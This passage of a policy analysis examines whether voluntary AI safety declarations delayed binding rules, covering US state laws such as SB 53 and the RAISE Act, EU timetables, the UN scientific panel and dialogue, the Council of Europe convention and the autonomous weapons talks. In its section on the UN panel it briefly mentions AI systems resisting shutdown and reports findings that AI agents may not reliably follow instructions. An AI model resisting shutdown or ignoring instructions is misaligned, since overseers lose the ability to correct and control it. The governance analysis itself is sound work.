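Some of the EU's binding rules have also been delayed. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems. The Commission had justified the change by citing late technical standards and the burden on companies. These reasons better explain why binding AI rules arrive late than any declaration does.

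### The United States

US federal policy changed with the presidency, despite the country's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, including steps to promote innovation and build infrastructure.

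Binding rules on frontier models came from the states. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He also noted that the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at the time of the Bletchley summit, was developing guidance on national security risks. Newsom therefore cited an institution that came out of the summit as a supporting argument for rejecting a binding rule.

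Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
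- protect employees who warn about serious dangers.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The law's opening findings are the best American evidence for the stepping-stone argument. Legislators noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and took this as proof that a legal duty was workable. Because not all of those developers reported consistently or fully enough, legislators concluded that reporting should be mandatory.

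This fits the explanation for the conflicting survey experiments, in which a voluntary step raises support for a law that copies it and lowers support for one that goes further. SB 53, which became law, mostly copies what companies had promised, while SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, went further. But two bills are far too few to test the explanation, and SB 53 also benefited from a year of work by an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto.

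SB 53 also keeps a weakness of the Seoul commitments, because developers still choose their own thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, which is a much more direct source for the act than the Seoul summit.

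Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them at the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Supporters of these efforts mostly argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China, so they had little need to claim that an international declaration had made the laws unnecessary.

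Trump and leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the administration said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

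These dates make the Accord easier to check than most international declarations. Anyone can ask in January whether the six companies have hired auditors. But the auditors will start a month before the standards are due, so their first task may be unclear.

The Accord could also displace binding rules more effectively than Bletchley. The federal government, which might otherwise write a statute, obtained the promises itself, and the companies could cite them when lobbying against state laws. Critics should watch whether the administration asks Congress in 2027 to override SB 53 on the grounds that the Accord already covers the same risks. If it does, it will be using a voluntary promise as an explicit reason to remove a law.

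### China

China's rules on public generative AI services require companies to register many of these services with the authorities and assess their security. A large part of the rules concerns banned political content. China has since made labels compulsory for AI-generated material. It has also published a voluntary national AI safety framework that discusses loss of control, which suggests that Chinese officials use the language of frontier risk, though mostly outside binding law. Without access to internal discussions, there is little basis for saying whether the summits influenced Chinese rules.

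### What the safety institutes and the scientific report changed

The institutions that came out of Bletchley may matter more than the declaration's text. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The United States announced its institute at about the same time as Britain. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and governments agreed at Seoul to link the institutes in a network.

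British ministers and MPs use these bodies' findings, as we would expect if the bodies had given governments a common way to describe AI risks. Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Before proposing the Manchester Compact, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The Commons committee drew on the institute's expertise to argue for legislation. So far, this shared evidence has led to budgets, speeches and a proposed declaration, but not a frontier AI law.

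The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is more likely to have influenced legislation. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto used the report's division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, then revised the bill to follow the group's recommendations. These few documented steps connect Bletchley to a statute. But the report contributed a description of the dangers, while most of the specific duties in SB 53 came from elsewhere.

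In Europe, experts who had worked on projects tied to the summits helped draft the Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, led the working group on reducing systemic risk. His two deputies there were Daniel Privitera, who had been a lead writer of the report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped found the British institute. The summits gave these experts experience and contacts that they then used in writing the code. But governments might have chosen many of the same people anyway, because few others knew the subject.

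A wider survey suggests that governments now discuss the same subjects but have not accepted the same duties. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

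Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and most definitions appeared in guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Britain's institute has the same limit, since the government wrote in 2024 that the institute "is not a regulator".

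Even where strong laws exist, they use different terms for key concepts. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the European law. A company could therefore have to report an event in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. If shared terms were the summits' main achievement, they should have helped most with incident reporting.

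Lawmakers had a practical reason not to copy the Bletchley definition of frontier AI, which covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. A company still training a model can't easily tell from that definition whether the model will fall under a law, so legislators needed a number. California and South Korea both use 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in Biden's executive order, which American officials wrote before the Bletchley summit. The summits therefore helped spread a list of dangers, but the thresholds used to determine which companies have legal duties came from national governments.

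The survey cannot show what the declarations caused. Critics can read the 22% as a sign that governments settled for soft rules after getting used to them at summits. Defenders can answer that general-purpose AI is a new subject for lawmakers and that guidance often comes before law. To choose between these readings, researchers would have to check in a few years how many of the soft provisions had become binding, and whether those that used a summit's terms had become binding more often than the rest.

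### Why comparing signatories with other countries says little

A simple comparison of how many signatories and non-signatories passed AI laws could mislead, because governments that are keen to regulate are also more likely to sign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 countries signed a declaration and 30 did not. Of the signatories, 20 were already keen to regulate, compared with 5 of the others. Keen countries have a 60% chance of passing a law and the rest have a 20% chance, whether or not they signed. On average, 14 signatories and 8 non-signatories would pass a law. Someone who saw only those totals might wrongly conclude that the declaration had produced the six extra laws.

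The bias could also run in the opposite direction. If some governments sign to avoid legislating, the signatories will include an unusual number of governments reluctant to regulate. The declaration would then seem to have prevented laws that those governments never intended to pass.

There are few useful non-signatories to compare with the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, because the organisers invited most countries with advanced AI industries and those countries signed. Britain and South Korea both signed the declaration and the Seoul texts, and each hosted a summit, yet only South Korea passed an AI law. Something else must explain the difference, such as party politics, relations with Washington or the strength of earlier bills.

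Following one bill at a time is more informative because researchers can see whether its wording changed after a summit, who asked for the change and what reasons they gave. The French, German and Italian proposal of November 2023 is useful because researchers can see which rule was at stake, which voluntary text the three governments preferred and how the dispute ended.

### What closed records could add

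Public statements are a poor guide to ministers' motives. A minister who shelves a bill to please Washington has good reason to talk about the AI Security Institute instead, and a minister who thinks voluntary testing is enough may never say so in public.

The most useful British papers would be those on the bill that the government pulled from the King's Speech in July 2024. If officials advised ministers that the Bletchley testing agreements were working well enough, that would be strong evidence that the agreements substituted for legislation. If they instead cited American objections, lack of parliamentary time or a dispute between departments, the agreements were probably irrelevant. Britain normally keeps such papers closed for about 20 years, and freedom of information law lets departments withhold advice on policy still being made.

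Lobbying records are available sooner but contain less information. California publishes which companies lobbied on a bill and how much they spent, and British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. These records can show that a developer met a minister shortly before a delay, but they rarely show what the developer said. Researchers would also need letters, briefing notes and draft amendments to find out whether companies offered voluntary promises in exchange for weaker rules.

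Interviews could fill some of the gaps, especially with former officials. People tend to remember their own decisions as principled, so researchers should interview both supporters and opponents of a bill and check their accounts against documents from the time. In Britain, they should ask whether any developer threatened to end the institute's early access if Parliament passed a law. The answer would show whether the government was responding to real pressure or may have given up a law to protect access that no developer had threatened to end.

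## What followed the UN resolutions and whether a treaty came closer

The General Assembly can vote to start negotiating a treaty, although it cannot impose rules on AI developers. It started negotiations on cybercrime in December 2019, when it voted 79 to 60 for a Russian proposal to set up a committee to draft a convention. The United States and the EU's members voted against the proposal but later joined the talks. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024.

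Most UN treaties go through similar stages, though some skip the second:

1. Governments discuss the subject.
2. The Assembly asks a body to suggest what a treaty might contain.
3. The Assembly gives a committee a mandate to negotiate.
4. Governments adopt a text, sign it and ratify it.

In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the General Assembly's first AI resolution, UN work on civilian AI was still at the discussion stage.

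### From two resolutions to a panel and a dialogue

Neither the American-led resolution of March 2024 nor the Chinese-led one of that July included a request to prepare a treaty. The UN's present AI bodies came mainly from the recommendations of a group of experts advising the secretary-general, António Guterres. In September 2024 the group proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology.

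The UN General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) cites the American and Chinese resolutions and three others, but traces the decision to create the bodies to the Compact. Diplomats routinely list earlier resolutions, so the mention is only slight evidence that the 2024 texts led to the new bodies.

There is better evidence that ideas carry over from one UN text to another, though sometimes in weaker form. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the UN human rights office urged governments in 2021 to "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The American-led resolution used nearly the same test but asked governments only to refrain from or stop using such systems.

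### What the panel and the dialogue may do

The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Each year they must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can report that AI systems sometimes resist being shut down, for example, but they can't recommend a limit on such systems.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defenders of the UN process often cite as a model, began with a stronger mandate than the AI panel. In December 1988 the Assembly asked for a review through the IPCC that would include elements for a possible climate convention, and governments adopted that convention less than four years later. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown. Nobody has asked the AI panel for elements of a treaty, and governments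 do not approve its reports.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Governments, companies and civil society groups discuss cooperation and share good practice there. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which does not commit governments to anything because they do not negotiate it. The Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI deal only with non-military AI.

The August 2025 resolution requires the co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments could use the review to propose treaty talks, although the resolution doesn't mention any. The Assembly may also decide at the review whether to continue the panel and the dialogue,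 so governments could let both lapse.

If the Assembly opened negotiations in late 2027 and they took as long as the cybercrime talks, governments would adopt a treaty in late 2032 and would then still need time to ratify it.

### What they have produced

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members and one Russian.

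In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel described the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI as "embryonic" and noted that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

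Defenders of declarations can fairly count the report as progress towards a shared language for AI risk. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented it as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. That matters because 118 of the 193 UN member states had no part in seven earlier major AI governance initiatives, according to UN advisers cited in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

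But the panel also described an "evidence dilemma" that weakens the case for moving slowly. Governments need evidence before they make important decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. A government could keep putting off considering rules until the next annual report and seem reasonable each time, though nothing suggests that any has done so yet.

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw governments and other participants converging in four areas, which the UN's technology office lists in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

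- AI has great promise but also wide-ranging risks.
- Countries differ greatly in their computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, especially those of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

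Hardly anyone would disagree with these points, and none covers what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model. At the meeting, Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. These could be useful, but none puts a legal duty on developers.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, made the best-argued criticism of the meeting in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They welcomed the wide participation, with more than half of the written suggestions coming from Asia and Africa. But they argued that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms under discussion, so the main task was to act on them. They wanted future dialogues to work towards mandatory disclosure, accountability and enforceable red lines for governments and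 frontier developers.

Aneja and Gupta's criticism is close to the diversion argument, but it shows only that the dialogue is weak. The dialogue takes two days a year, plus consultations beforehand, which is a small part of a foreign ministry's time. The criticism would support the diversion argument if governments that wanted to start treaty talks had agreed to wait until the dialogue was over, but they give no example of one that did.

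### Pressure for a binding agreement

The most specific demand came from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had neither reached such an agreement nor begun formal negotiations on one.

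The panel's two co-chairs personally support international red lines, but they lead a body that may not recommend them. Governments that dislike red lines could use the co-chairs' support to question the panel's neutrality. That support also suggests that working inside a weak UN process doesn't make people give up on stronger rules.

In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, which only invites governments to explore a new institution. This is less than the Red Lines campaigners wanted, but because the call came from governments, it may have a better chance of reaching the Assembly's agenda. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) also urged legal action that month in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, in response to warnings from the heads of AI companies.

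President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue", and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this statement and those of ten other governments from the same week. Erdoğan's is the only one that explicitly calls for a convention.

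The other speakers mostly had different priorities. Leaders from Barbados and South Africa wanted a say in any future rules, and those from Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo worried about falling further behind. Pakistan took the idea of slowing frontier AI seriously but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively.

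These statements weaken the critics' argument. A declaration can reduce demand for a frontier AI treaty only where that demand exists, and many governments seem to want computing power and influence more than limits on American and Chinese developers. Some also fear that such limits would keep them permanently behind. This distributive conflict would exist without any declaration, and according to Shaffer and Pollack, conflicts of this kind make binding agreements difficult.

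### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has objected to global control of AI since well before the autumn declarations. In September 2025 the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It voted against the panel's members five months later and stayed away from the Geneva dialogue.

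The Trump administration has opposed even a UN panel that is not allowed to make recommendations. This fits poorly with the view that declarations displaced a treaty in Washington's case, because a government that uses declarations to avoid a treaty should be glad to support weak texts at the UN. The administration does not oppose every weak text, since it endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration in 2026. Its objection seems to be partly to the UN as a forum, and a stronger UN text would not overcome that.

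The position was different in March 2024, when the Biden administration led the first resolution. No government was then asking the Assembly to negotiate a frontier AI treaty, and six months later the administration signed the Council of Europe's binding convention. These facts make it less likely that the administration was trying to get a mild text adopted before anyone proposed a strict one.

China presents itself as the supporter of UN rules. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose a world AI organisation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Mills reports that in October 2026 it published a "Xiong'an Vision" that favours UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation for developing countries.

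It is less clear how much China would accept. Jianyun Huang, the legal scholar who wrote the Völkerrechtsblog article, wants the proposed organisation to rest on a treaty with binding safety standards and a way to monitor compliance, but this is Huang's proposal and not the Chinese government's. The treaty would begin as a general framework, and governments would add stricter protocols as they agreed on them.

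China also gives up little by supporting a treaty while the United States refuses to negotiate. It gains goodwill among developing countries without having to say whether foreign inspectors could examine a Chinese model. Its support may still be sincere. A group of governments could test that by circulating a draft with a specific inspection clause and asking China to comment.

### The vote of November 2026

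In late November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The draft would not create binding rules. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and it deals with support for the panel and the dialogue. Most of the objections were about procedure, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported:

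- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it would influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had held substantive discussions.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that there was no consensus.

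The EU's argument comes closest to using an existing process as a reason to stop. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of trying to postpone important decisions, but the draft contained no binding rule for them to block. Mexico voted in favour and still asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue, so concern for the existing process was not just an excuse for voting no.

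Norway voted against the draft two months after helping launch the Call for Control. This suggests that the governments most interested in controlling frontier models are partly different from those most interested in a larger role for the UN. A treaty proposal would probably need support from both groups to pass the Assembly. Supporters of the Call could offer developing countries computing power and a say in the new institution in return for their votes on testing and incident reporting.

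There is only modest evidence that treaty supporters have built on the earlier UN texts. The Red Lines campaigners said an agreement should build on and enforce existing frameworks and voluntary company commitments, while Aneja and Gupta want the dialogue itself to create obligations. In the passage Jahangir and Hendrix quote, Erdoğan based his appeal on how overdue a legal framework was, not on any progress the resolutions had made.

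There is even less evidence that opponents of a treaty have used the resolutions as an excuse. None of the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected includes the argument that the resolutions make a treaty unnecessary. Governments may make that argument in private, but the United States does not need a milder excuse because it openly rejects UN control. Japan's prime minister cited the voluntary Hiroshima process when setting out the country's approach, but not as a reason to reject a treaty.

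### A binding treaty that asks little

Governments completed one AI treaty in these years, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits did not stop it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, had begun work on its framework convention before the Bletchley summit. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members joined the negotiations. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, six months after Bletchley and four days before Seoul.

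The convention opened for signature that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year later nobody had ratified it, so for at least that year the treaty's obligations had no legal force.

The main dispute in the talks was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover public authorities by default and let each party decide whether to add companies. The European Commission resisted, and campaigners warned that the treaty would leave out the businesses that build most AI.

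The compromise lets parties deal with companies through "other appropriate measures", which leaves a large gap. A government could ratify the convention, declare a voluntary code as its measure for frontier developers, and argue that it had met its obligations. Other parties might object that a code was too weak to serve the treaty's purpose, but no court would automatically rule on the dispute. The convention also does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

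The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. But the convention sets no threshold for the most capable models and doesn't require anyone to test them before release.

| Text | Legally binding? | Duties specific to the most capable models | Who checks? |
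|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | No | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks a company cannot reduce enough | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | None | The parties, through reports to one another |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, which can impose fines |

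On paper, frontier developers have more to do under the voluntary Seoul commitments than under the binding convention. The Seoul commitments have no legal force, and several companies have broken them. But a government could comply fully with the convention and still require very little of these companies. If the Bletchley Declaration had displaced a treaty like this one, the loss would have made little difference to the safety of frontier models.

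The convention may become more useful, because its parties will meet regularly and could negotiate a protocol on general-purpose models.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Support for a binding rule has been much broader on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject that December by 152 votes to four, and another a year later by 166 to three. Governments kept up pressure for a treaty and arranged further talks through these resolutions, but the Assembly didn't open negotiations.

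The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Halfway through the review conference in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

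Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which would mainly restate existing law.
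4. During Friday night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a text that kept the word "negotiate" but no longer promised a treaty. Russia still refused.
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. Israel also opposed a binding treaty, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). Guterres's deadline will pass without a binding treaty.

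Russia's refusal is enough to explain this result. It would have had the same veto if nobody had written a declaration on military AI. Opposition from one or two powerful states could also explain the lack of a frontier AI treaty.

The weapons talks are an imperfect comparison, however, because governments had adopted voluntary texts there too, including 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 an American official told the talks that a non-binding code of conduct would be better than a treaty, which clearly fits the critics' claim that governments offer voluntary texts instead of binding rules. Yet the parties never adopted the code, and the United States was still resisting a treaty five years later, so its resistance did not depend on having the code in place.

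A declaration also can't do much harm to a treaty that was already unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons treaty has a 3% chance in Geneva, where Russia holds a veto, and a 50% chance in a forum that decides by majority. Declarations could then lower its chances by at most three percentage points in Geneva, but by as much as 50 in the other forum. Critics should therefore look hardest at forums where willing governments could go ahead without the opponents.

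After the same Geneva forum failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a treaty in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2027. If the weak agreement of November 2026, with its promise to "elaborate" something, keeps them in Geneva for the next two years, it will have delayed a treaty that they could have written without Russia.
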